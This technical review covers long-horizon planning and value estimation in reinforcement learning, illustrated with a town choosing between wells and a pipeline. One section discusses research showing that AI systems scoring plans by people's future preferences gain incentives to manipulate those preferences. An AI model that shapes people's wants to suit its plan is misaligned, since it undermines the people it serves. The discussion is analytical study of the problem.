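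Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, a task of more than 20,000 actions. An updated edition of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the recordings at 2,500 hours of play. The result is weaker evidence of long-range evaluation than the length of the task suggests. Hafner and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of its value and one 20,000 steps away for practically nothing. The value function therefore cannot have connected the first few actions to the diamond. Presumably the agent learned most of the sequence by imitating players who knew how to reach diamonds and by practising on several tasks.

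### Planners of 2025 and 2026

*World-Value-Action Model* (2026) traces the development from MuZero and Dreamer to TD-MPC2, a planner for continuous control, and to the large multi-task world models of 2025. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a typical TD-MPC planner as having a world model that predicts compressed states, a reward model for the next step, a policy, and several value functions trained in parallel.

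Some new planners leave out the value function. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), for example, scores a plan by comparing its last predicted state with a goal state. Looking ten years ahead, such a planner would give the best possible score to a plan that brings the aquifer to the target level in year ten, even if salt water ruins it in year eleven.

Other planners get their value estimates from language models. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) gives a language model the discount factor, a description of the environment and a list of relevant facts, and asks it to estimate the total future reward from a given state. This needs no long training run, but the prompt doesn't ensure that the estimates for successive states satisfy the Bellman equation.

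*Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) points out that learning to predict the next state does not teach an agent how much reward will follow from it. Early in training, an agent that uses short imagined rollouts updates its policy using value estimates that have not yet been corrected by real returns.

### When a model predicts only values

MuZero's hidden state does not have to contain the Go board. It only has to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy. The general idea behind such models is *value equivalence*. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions v if, for each of them and from every state, it gives the same number for

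E[ r + γv(s′) ]

as the real environment does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that fewer models qualify as the two sets grow, until only the true one is left. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) studies a version that requires only that the model give each policy its true value, and uses it to explain MuZero's training.

A small model can be good enough for evaluating one set of policies but may mislead a planner about policies outside that set. Suppose a town has always pumped lightly from its aquifer, and the aquifer has always refilled by spring. A model in which the water level never changes predicts the value of light pumping perfectly. For heavy pumping, the same model predicts that the town will get more water each year without the level falling, so a planner that uses it will recommend heavy pumping.

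*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) looked for this problem in MuZero agents trained on three deterministic games: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Atari's Breakout. Even for the agents' own behaviour, the model's value errors grew steadily over horizons of five to ten steps. Across all action sequences of a fixed length (eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two games), the model's value errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later. Searching more deeply will not help if the model does not assign higher values to better policies.

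He et al. next ran the search without the learned policy's recommendations, and replaced the value function with random rollouts so that the result would depend on the model. This free search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but much worse than free search with the true rules. When they restored the recommendations, planning did modestly better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. They conclude that the learned policy both speeds up the search and keeps it near actions whose results the model predicts well.

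These findings come from small games with short horizons, and they may not carry over to MuZero variants with additional training objectives. They are compatible with MuZero's strength at Go, where the search used both the learned policy and the value function. Still, they give reason to doubt such a model's evaluation of a plan unlike any the agent has tried. The learned policy protects the planner from the model's mistakes by steering it away from unfamiliar plans, but the plan being considered for the town may be unfamiliar.

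### Keeping forecasts separate from preferences

A value-equivalent model also fits only the rewards it was trained on. If residents decide next year that they care about the wetland, a model that learned only the value of cheap water may not represent what pumping does to wetlands. The town would then have to retrain the model before using it to plan for the new preference.

Peter Dayan's *successor representation*, from 1993, avoids this by predicting where a policy leads without saying how good it is. For a starting state s and any other state x, it gives the expected discounted number of visits to x:

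M^π(s, x) = E[ 1(s₀ = x) + γ · 1(s₁ = x) + γ² · 1(s₂ = x) + … ]

where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If R(x) is the score of being in state x for one step, then

V^π(s) = Σ_x M^π(s, x) · R(x)

M says nothing about preferences, and R says nothing about what will happen.

Suppose heavy pumping would leave the aquifer full for ten years, low for the next ten and dry from then on. At γ = 0.95, the discounted time in each state is about 8.0 years full, 4.8 low and 7.2 dry. If water is worth 4 a year while any remains, heavy pumping is worth 4 × 12.8, or about 51, which is more than the pipeline's 40. If residents then decide that a dry wetland is a loss of 3 a year, the town can keep the same forecast of the aquifer and subtract 3 × 7.2. Heavy pumping is then worth about 30, which is less than the pipeline.

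M satisfies a Bellman equation in which the reward is replaced by 1 if the current state is x and 0 otherwise, so an agent can learn M by temporal differences. Storing M as a table is practical only when there are few states. *Gamma-models* replace the table with a neural network that samples future states, each with probability equal to its share of discounted time. The average score of these samples, divided by 1 − γ, is the value. The network can sample a state many steps ahead without generating the steps in between. *Temporal difference flows* do the same with flow matching, a technique for turning random noise into data. Dreamer 4's world model also builds on flow matching.

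Separating forecasts from preferences has limits. M describes one policy, and a new preference will usually make another policy best, so the town needs forecasts for every policy it might want to compare. The states must also record whatever residents may later care about, such as salt. A value computed from M alone is a sum over separate states, so it cannot reflect preferences about order, such as never having two dry years in a row, unless the state includes last year's conditions. Finally, M's forecasts of late stages are learned from its own estimates, as a value function's are, so poor data on failing aquifers makes both less accurate.

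### How errors grow with distance

The discount factor sets the weight of distant rewards and determines how much damage a model error can do. A reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.7 per cent of its size at γ = 0.99 and about 61 per cent at γ = 0.999.

The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, connects a model's one-step error to the error in its values. Let ε be the largest difference between the true and the predicted probability of any event at the next step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Assume that the model gets the rewards themselves right. A wrong forecast of the next state can then shift the value by at most γε/(1 − γ). From the next state on, the same problem starts again, discounted by γ. So the largest possible error Δ satisfies

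Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

For a one-step error of 0.001, the bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99 and 999 out of a possible 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

The bound is somewhat pessimistic, and a simple example shows the largest error that can actually occur. Suppose each year is worth 1 until a disaster and 0 afterwards, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. A model that leaves out the disaster has a one-step error of 0.001. At γ = 0.99 it predicts a value of 100, when the true value is about 91. At γ = 0.999 it predicts 1,000, when the true value is about 500. No model with this one-step error can be further off, because the true and predicted futures can be paired so that they diverge with a probability of at most 0.001 at each step, and they earn the same rewards until they diverge.

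Raising the discount factor therefore increases the worst possible error from 9 per cent of the total to 50 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed. The model could also look excellent in tests, since there is a 37 per cent chance that a thousand years of observations would contain no disaster. A lower discount factor reduces the error only because it gives less weight to the years in which the disaster would do harm.

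*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for tasks of fixed length. If a task has H stages and ends in a score between 0 and 1, the predicted score is off by at most Hε plus the evaluator's error. An agent that picks the option with the best predicted score loses at most twice this bound, and it loses nothing if the best option leads by more than twice the bound. A rough long-range forecast can therefore be good enough when one plan is far better than the rest.

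### Language-model agents that look ahead

An agent built on a language model can read a description of a predicted future and judge it in words, but it may not know how to use predictions, even perfect ones. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine image-reading models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At each turn, an agent could act or try an action in a simulator. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct.

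Average success fell for six of the nine models when they had the simulator, rose slightly for two and stayed level for one. GPT-5 used the simulator in only about a fifth of cases, and its average rose from 0.47 to 0.48, with a clear gain on the frozen lake task (0.77 to 0.89). Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every case and fell from 0.35 to 0.27. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, performance dropped further. Agents often planned the same move repeatedly without making it.

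The experiment does not show that accurate foresight is useless. In the published procedure, a simulated step uses one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real step does, so some failures may come from lost turns rather than poor judgement. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and none was trained to use a simulator.

Training does seem to help. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides before each action how many steps to imagine, from zero up to a maximum. A language model fine-tuned on records of the environment serves as the world model, and the agent reads the imagined steps before it acts. To teach the agent how far to look ahead, the researchers first found the best lookahead length for each action in expert demonstrations. They scored each length by how likely it made the expert's action, minus a small penalty for every imagined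 step. The agent then practised in the real environment with the same kind of penalty.

With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, this agent completed 88.6 per cent of household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, against 82.1 per cent for the best rival method and 70.7 per cent for plain imitation of the experts. Without practice in the real environment it completed only 71.4 per cent, so lookahead added little until the agent had learned when to use it. The world model's facts became less accurate with each further step of lookahead, and success peaked at three steps, a far shorter horizon than forty years of pumping.

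Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, put the world model and the value function into a single language model of 2 billion parameters. Before acting, it writes a short forecast of what will happen and a probability q that its plan will succeed, which is a value estimate in words. After each attempt, training rewards the forecast with

I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the plan works and −0.64 if it fails, and on average the model earns most by stating the true probability. The training also rewards forecasts whose key points come true.

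On seven sets of questions that require searching for information, this model averaged 50.6, against 48.7 for one that forecasts states but gives no probability. Most of that gap comes from the special training, since a model that gave a probability but had only ordinary reinforcement learning scored 49.1. Practising the forecasting format without the earlier training in prediction did not help. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained this way scored 37.4, slightly below the 38.2 of a model that wrote no forecasts.

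Lee and colleagues leave out the forecast altogether. Their agents write machine-learning programs, and running each candidate can take hours. Some earlier agents used a language model to reason about how two programs would run and then pick the better one, but large general models were right only about 60 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model, ForeCritic, to predict directly which program would score higher, using 5,000 pairs of programs with known test scores. It was right on 79.4 per cent of 12,438 other pairs, and on 71.5 per cent of the 501 pairs in which neither program had appeared in training. In three agents, ForeCritic cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. Average scores stayed within 0.01 in two agents and rose from 0.527 to 0.607 in the third, though each result comes from a single run of each of ten tasks.

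They argue theoretically that a forecast computed from the task and the code adds no information to them, so it cannot improve on the best possible direct choice. This is true of an ideal chooser, but, as they acknowledge, a real model may still choose better after working through the steps. They also show how forecasting can lead to worse choices. A model that learns to predict a whole log may fit the many lines about progress at the expense of the one line containing the score, and so prefer the worse program every time.

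ForeCritic predicts directly which option will probably win, but not by how much, and this weakness matters more for aquifers than for programs. The town's wells beat the pipeline with probability 0.7, so a planner relying on this kind of prediction would choose the wells, even though a town that never stops pumping can expect only 10 from them, compared with 40 from the pipeline. Lee and colleagues also draw this distinction and define a second kind of model that predicts the expected score, but they did not train one. Either kind must learn from thousands of finished examples, and no one has forty years of results for thousands of aquifers.

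## Why uncertainty, later actions and their effects must be predicted together

The sum that ruled out the wells assumed that the town would keep pumping whatever the gauges showed. A town that always stops at the first decline loses only 20 on a fragile aquifer, not 200:

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 70 − 6 = 64

The wells now beat the pipeline's 40 because the town will act differently years after it drills. The rock, the wells and the residents' wishes are the same as before.

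Most towns fall between always stopping and never stopping. If the town stops at the first decline with probability p, the wells are worth 10 + 54p. At p = 0.5 they are worth 37, which is less than the pipeline's 40. The wells are the better choice only if p is above 30/54, or about 0.56.

So the planner has to forecast a later decision, which will depend on what the town has learned by then. Separate forecasts of the aquifer and of the town's behaviour are not enough, even if both are accurate, because they leave out how the two are related. Suppose the aquifer has a 30 per cent chance of being fragile, and the town always stops pumping at the first decline. Only fragile aquifers decline, so the town also has a 30 per cent chance of stopping, and it stops in exactly those futures where stopping helps. A planner that treats the two forecasts as independent gives a town on a fragile aquifer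 only a 30 per cent chance of stopping. It values the wells at 10 + 54 × 0.3, or about 26, and builds the pipeline.

The plan can also change p. A town with wells and no pipeline may have no other source of water when the level drops, and after ten good years it may have farms and houses that depend on the wells. If p is 0.9 on the day the council promises to stop, but would be 0.4 by the time of the first decline, the wells are worth about 32, not 59, because the planner needs to use the value of p that would result from drilling.

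### Planning over beliefs

One way to keep these forecasts together is to make the agent's knowledge part of the state. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, describe a standard version, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The planner works with pairs (s, h), where s is the visible state and h is the history of actions and observations so far. The history determines how probable the agent considers each candidate model M of the world. The probability of seeing s′ next is then an average over the candidates:

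P(s′ | s, h, a) = Σ_M P(M | h) · M(s′ | s, a)

The Bellman equation for the best policy now includes beliefs:

V*(s, h) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, h, a) · V*(s′, h′) ]

where h′ is the old history with a and s′ added.

The planner works backwards from the town's last decision. After a decline the aquifer must be fragile, so stopping is worth −20 and continuing to pump is worth −200, and the planner chooses to stop. If no decline ever comes, the wells are worth 100. The expected value is 64. The planner does not need a separate estimate of p, because it works out the best later action for each possible reading.

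The same equation gives the value of information. If a geological survey revealed the type of aquifer before the town chose, the town could drill if the rock was robust and build the pipeline if it was fragile, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. The survey is worth more to a town that would react worse to bad news later. It is worth up to 42 to a town that never stops in time and up to 18 to one that always does.

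Real readings are rarely so clear. Suppose a fragile aquifer shows an early decline with probability 0.9, and a robust one does so with probability 0.2 because of dry years. A decline then raises the probability that the aquifer is fragile from 0.3 to about 0.66, and the planner has to value every possible later reading from that new belief. With two actions and three possible readings a year, there are 6⁴⁰, or about 10³¹, possible histories over forty years. Some histories lead to the same belief and can share a value, but in general the exact solution is intractable.

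Guez and colleagues approximate Bayes-optimal planning by sampling. Each simulation draws one candidate model from the agent's current beliefs and uses it for the whole imagined future. The search tree branches only on actions and observations, not on which model the simulation drew. In the town's tree, only simulations with a fragile aquifer would reach the branch "drilled, then saw a decline", so stopping would have the higher value there, and the search would come to choose it without applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. With enough simulations, the search's values converge on the Bayes-optimal ones.

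On the test problem Grid10, this method earned an average total reward of 32.7, against 21.8 for the best competing method. On the Double-loop problem it scored only slightly higher, 387.6 against 386. It also handled a grid with infinitely many cells, which almost no earlier method of this kind could do.

An approach that needs less computation is to draw one model at each step and take the action that would be best if that model were true. Such a planner would never pay for the survey, because each model it draws already specifies the type of aquifer. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) write in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that a main attraction of the Bayesian approach is that the agent's uncertainty guides its choice between exploring and using what it already knows. A planner gets the full benefit only if it accounts for its future beliefs as well as its present ones.

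"Bayes-optimal" means best according to the agent's starting beliefs. If the town had begun with a 5 per cent probability of a fragile aquifer, wells that never stop pumping would have scored 85, and more search would not have changed that figure. The maximum in the equation also assumes that the planner will make the later decisions itself and make them well. If the council controls the pumps, the planner has to replace that maximum with a forecast of the council's behaviour, which makes the score 10 + 54p again.

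### Mistaking luck for skill

Some agents learn one model of whole records, with actions and outcomes in a single sequence, and choose actions based on what people did in the records that ended well. Suppose the records cover a thousand towns. Five hundred built pipelines and scored 40. The other five hundred drilled wells and never stopped pumping; 350 of them scored 100 and 150 scored −200. Every record with a score of 100 comes from a town that drilled, so an agent that aims for 100 will drill and expect 100, even though the towns that drilled averaged 10.

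Selecting only the successes removed the 150 ruined towns from the sample, which made drilling appear responsible for results that were due to good rock. The selected records also contain no declines, so an agent that imitates them has no example of when to stop.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the mathematics for a family of methods that turn planning into a question of this kind. They add a yes-or-no variable Oₜ to each step, which means "this step was optimal" and is true with probability exp(rₜ). (Subtracting a constant from all rewards keeps this probability at or below 1.) The planner then assumes that every Oₜ is true and infers the actions. The probability of each future becomes proportional to

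(its probability in the world) × exp(its total reward)

If every action has a certain result, this works as ordinary planning does, since the possible future with the highest reward becomes the most probable one. When chance plays a part, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ]

where an ordinary planner would use r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]. The exponential lets one very good outcome outweigh all the others. For wells that never stop pumping,

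log(0.7 × e¹⁰⁰ + 0.3 × e⁻²⁰⁰) ≈ 99.6

The method subtracts only 0.4 for the 30 per cent chance of ruin.

Levine explains the error as the agent assuming that it can control the world. When the agent assumes it will succeed, it changes the probabilities of the world's responses as well as those of its own actions. Here the assumption reduces the probability of a fragile aquifer from 0.3 to less than 10⁻¹³⁰, so the agent plans as if it could choose whether the aquifer is fragile.

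Scaling the rewards down doesn't solve the problem. If we divide them all by 1,000, the wells score about 19 in the original units, which is correctly below the pipeline's score. But the method picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the scaled scores. Those scores are now nearly equal, so it would build the pipeline only 50.5 per cent of the time.

Levine's repair holds the world's probabilities at their true values and adjusts only the policy. The value of an action is then r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] again, and the value of a state is a smoothed maximum over actions, log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)). The wells score 10, and the policy chooses the pipeline almost every time. The agent now maximises expected reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) recommends a modified method, K-learning, for agents that must also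 learn how the world works.

#### Asking a sequence model for a high return

Decision Transformer and related systems make the same mistake with recorded behaviour. They learn to predict the next action from the current state and the return that followed. The user then enters a high target return, and the agent takes the predicted action.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the failure in a small gambling game with three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the records contain all three actions equally often, a third of those with a reward of exactly 1 come from the losing gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would only make its estimates of these proportions more precise. Paster and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks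 hid the problem because Atari games and simulated walking robots are nearly deterministic, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again.

They also prove that, given unlimited data, an agent of this type can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a record reached it gives no further information about how the world responded to the actions. A return of 100 from wells does not meet this condition, because a record with that return shows that the rock was robust.

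Their fix, ESPER, changes the target given to the agent. It first sorts the records into clusters, and training penalises any clustering that helps a second network predict the world's next state. This penalty pushes information about luck out of the clusters, while another training term keeps information about the agent's behaviour in them. ESPER then labels each record with its cluster's average return and trains the policy on those averages. The scores below are scaled so that the best possible policy averages 1.

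| Task | Asking for a return | CQL, a value-based method | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the town example, ESPER should produce three clusters, with averages of 10 for drilling without stopping, 40 for the pipeline, and 64 for drilling and stopping at the first decline. An agent that asks for 64 then gets the right policy. But sorting the records is hard because, if a town's aquifer never declined, its record doesn't show whether the town would have stopped. The method has to divide such records between the two drilling clusters in the right proportions, or their averages will be wrong.

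### When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

A related error can occur even when no one asks the model for success. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's games, without data on where the prize was, learns that whichever box the player opens contains the prize, which is correct when the player is the expert.

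Now suppose the model plays the game itself. It opens box 1 at random, treats that choice as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. The right probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which breaks the link between the action and whatever normally causes it. If θ is the location of the prize, then

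P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ), but P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The model can still learn about θ from what it finds in the box.

The town could make this mistake by learning from towns where hydrologists had tested the rock and wells were drilled only if the aquifer was robust. A model trained on those towns' records without the hydrologists' reports learns that every aquifer with wells is robust. If it then treats its own proposal to drill as evidence that this town's aquifer is robust, it will predict a value of 100, even though nobody has tested the rock here. Including the reports in the training data and giving the agent a report on this town's rock would remove the problem.

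Applying the do-rule requires knowing what causes what. If pumping water back into the ground makes an aquifer robust, choosing to do so should change the forecast. Ortega and colleagues report that a supervised model can learn to treat some data as evidence and some as interventions if it is trained with counterfactual error signals for the interventions. They also trace the failure of goal-conditioned planning to confusing the two, because choosing a target return is an action, and treating it as an observation gives false information about the world.

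*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds the rule into an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its interactions. After each step, the agent reweights each explanation only by how well that explanation predicted the world's response, ignoring the probability it gave to the agent's own action.

#### An argument for counting them

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues take the opposite view in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes, including the agent itself, and update those beliefs on their own actions as well as their observations. The argument for this is that other agents may resemble them. Two AI systems may be copies of one model, or may have learned similar solutions to similar problems, so what one does is evidence about what the other will do.

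Suppose two towns share an aquifer and use the same planning program. If both pump lightly, each gets 60. If both pump heavily, each gets 20. If only one pumps heavily, it gets 80 and the other gets nothing. A planner that treats the neighbour's choice as fixed will always pump heavily, because that is worth 20 more whatever the neighbour does. A planner that expects the neighbour to make the same choice with probability 0.9 gets a different answer:

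pump lightly: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54

pump heavily: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26

This is a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, which philosophers still dispute. The second calculation is correct under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, because this town's choice does not cause the neighbour's. Meulemans and colleagues use the evidential version partly because it allows such cooperation, and partly for the practical reason that current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions.

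An agent that updates on its own actions needs a model that can distinguish correlations that remain when the agent itself chooses the action from those that disappear. The link between drilling and good rock came from the hydrologists' reports, so it disappears when an agent without a report decides. The link between the two towns comes from their shared program, so it remains because that program is still running when the agent decides. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if its set of possible universes covers the real one, including the agent itself. An agent that had drilled many times would therefore learn that its own drilling is no sign of good rock, but a town that drills only once would learn this too late to change its decision.

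An agent cannot evaluate an action by conditioning on it if it is certain it will not take that action, because the probability of any outcome given the action is then zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe a stranger failure in an agent that reasons by logical proof and has to choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. If it searches long enough, it proves that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent does take the five, which makes "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" true, as any if-then statement with a false condition is in logic. More reasoning does not correct the mistake, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the ten.

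Meulemans and colleagues avoid the division by zero by requiring the agent's model to give every possible history a nonzero probability. Every action then has a forecast, but an agent that never drills still gets no data to correct its forecast for wells.

### Forecasting one's own later decisions

An agent can also use a model of itself to save effort in planning. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define Self-AIXI, a relative of the ideal agent AIXI that does not search through all its future actions. It keeps one mixture of possible environments, ξ, and another of possible policies, ζ, weighted by how well each has predicted its own past behaviour. It then chooses

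argmax_a Q(h, a), with Q computed for environment ξ and later actions from ζ

The agent picks the best action now, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts. Each choice is at least as good as the one the self-model predicted, and it becomes new data for the self-model, which gradually learns to predict such improvements. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, because we plan without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

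The aquifer example shows how this can go wrong early on. Suppose the agent's self-model predicts that it will stop at the first decline with probability 0.3. The agent then values the wells at 26 and builds the pipeline instead. If it had drilled, it would have compared −20 with −200 at the first decline and stopped, so the true p is 1 and the wells were worth 64. Because it built the pipeline, it never reaches the situation that would show its self-model is wrong.

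Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's over time, in expectation. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies includes Self-AIXI's own, along with a further condition that they consider plausible but do not prove. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

Later work has addressed both assumptions. Meulemans and colleagues and the 2025 work on grains of truth both construct a set of policies that contains the agent's own. Both use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the original assumptions unjustified and proposes that Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action, which allows convergence to be proved without those assumptions. Random actions would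 eventually reveal that the agent does stop in time, but they are a poor way for a town to learn this, since one might be to drill into fragile rock.

Looking further ahead also helps. An agent that optimises its next two decisions and uses its self-model only after that would predict that it will stop, and would value the wells at 64. Meulemans and colleagues define such a planner for any number of steps k. They explain that its effective horizon grows with learning, because once the self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, planning k steps before using it works like planning 2k steps ahead, and so on.

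#### Value estimates from an older policy

A value function learned under an older policy has the same weakness as an inaccurate self-model. If it was trained on data from towns that stopped at the first decline only 30 per cent of the time, it values wells at 26, although an improved agent that always stops would get 64. A planner that simulates a few years and then relies on the old value function will underrate the wells by 38, even with a perfect world model.

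The bias lowers the estimated value of actions that turn out well only if someone handles the consequences well, such as keeping a reserve or trying something that can be reversed. It favours actions that leave little to decide later, such as building the pipeline. If the value function isn't updated as the agent improves, it will still favour plans that suited the earlier, less capable agent.

MuZero reduces this lag by continually retraining its value function on new games. The town cannot do that, because a new policy has no forty-year record. Meulemans and colleagues propose a value function that forecasts changes in the agent's own policy and in the other agents around it. For example, if the farmers near the aquifer are learning to drill deeper, their past pumping is a poor guide to how much they will pump in the future.

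Expecting a more capable successor can also make the planner overconfident. If the planner assumes that its successor will certainly stop after a decline, it values the wells at 64 and drills. If the successor stops only 40 per cent of the time, the wells are worth about 32 and the pipeline is the better choice. The planner needs evidence of how the successor behaves after a decline, not just evidence that it is more capable.

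### People whose preferences the plan changes

A plan can change what people want as well as later actions. This is a different problem from the loaded survey discussed earlier, which gave false evidence about residents' preferences. Here the preferences really change, and people report them honestly.

Suppose the aquifer is robust, but pumping will drain a wetland that residents love. At present they would value each decade with the wetland and expensive water at 30, and each decade with cheap water and no wetland at 10. After one decade of cheap water they would no longer miss the wetland. They would then value a cheap-water decade at 45 and a wetland decade at 15. With the pipeline, the wetland survives and their preferences stay as they are. Over three decades, the totals depend on whose preferences the evaluator uses:

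| Preferences used for scoring | Pipeline | Wells |
|---|---|---|
| Those that residents hold today | 90 | 30 |
| Those that they hold in each decade | 90 | 100 |
| Those that they hold at the end | 90 | 135 |

A perfect joint forecast would give every number in this table and still not tell the town which row to use.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Each possible reward function R_θ depends on a person's current preferences, θ, which can change with time and with the AI system's actions. The same step from one state to another can therefore get different scores under different values of θ. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment in this setting and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse for practical use. It also finds that existing alignment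 techniques can give a system incentives to influence people in questionable ways.

Scoring by today's preferences protects residents from an agent that would change those preferences to suit its plan. But people can have good reasons to change their minds. If residents would come to value cheap water because it ended an outbreak of disease, this rule would still score the result by their earlier preferences. It also gives no weight to people not yet born.

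If the agent scores plans by the preferences people hold at the end, it has an incentive to produce people who are easy to satisfy. It gives the wells 135 because it applies the new preferences even to the first decade, which residents disliked at the time. Scoring each decade by the preferences people held during it avoids applying new preferences to earlier years. But the wells still score highest, and their score would be higher still if the agent could change people's minds sooner.

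Another option is to use the preferences that residents would have developed without the agent's influence. This removes the reward for manipulating them, but it requires forecasting a world that nobody will observe, so no one can check the forecast directly. Other influences would also still shape residents' preferences in that world. If a water company's advertising would have turned them against the wetland, the agent would treat that opposition as what they want.

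The agent could also look only one step ahead, so that it gains nothing from changing what people will want later. This removes the motive for slow manipulation, but the agent could still change people within a single step. It would also ignore the long-run consequences that the town needs it to evaluate.

The most cautious rule is to act only if a plan is better under every set of preferences that residents might come to hold. The pipeline scores higher under today's preferences, by 90 to 30, and the wells score higher under the later ones, by 135 to 45, so neither plan passes. The agent would then build nothing and leave the town without water, which residents would not want under either set of preferences.

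## Having people judge outcomes after they have been simulated

The values that residents put on the wetland were already given as numbers. In practice, designers have to infer such numbers from people's judgements. A common method is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which clip in each pair is better, and fit an evaluator to thousands of their answers. An answer's usefulness for evaluating long-run consequences depends on what the person was judging.

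### What a preference between two clips expresses

Most designers assume that people tend to prefer the clip that collects more reward. Under this *partial return* reading,

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(reward in clip 1 − reward in clip 2)

The logistic function turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large difference into near certainty. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also look at where each clip starts and ends. In their model, people tend to prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far its choices fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have certain results,

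regret = V*(start) − [reward in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the value of a state under the best possible policy.

The two readings can rank the same clips in opposite orders. Suppose each clip covers two years in a different town, with no discounting. One town pumps heavily from its aquifer and earns 4 a year, while the other spends 3 a year refilling its aquifer.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
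|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pumping | 8 | 70 | 40 | 22 |
| Refilling | −6 | 60 | 66 | 0 |

People will almost certainly choose hard pumping if they judge by partial return, and refilling if they judge by regret. Knox and colleagues make the same point by comparing a car speeding towards a wall with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher reward because it hasn't hit anything yet.

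When chance plays a part, they define regret as the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the clip's steps. V*(s) is the expected return from acting optimally from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. This removes luck from the judgement. For a town that would never stop pumping, the wells are worth 10 on average and the pipeline 40, so drilling has a regret of 30 even if the rock turns out to be robust and the wells yield 100. Partial return would favour drilling in that case because it counts the lucky yield.

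To see whether the partial return or regret model better fits real answers, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Fifty of them supplied 1,812 usable preferences between pairs of clips. The partial return model typically gave a probability of about 54 per cent to the answer a person chose, and the regret model about 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The difference is small, but among pairs with the same gap in reward, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more. Evaluators fitted under the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when they had few answers to learn from, though both models worked with about 180 answers or more.

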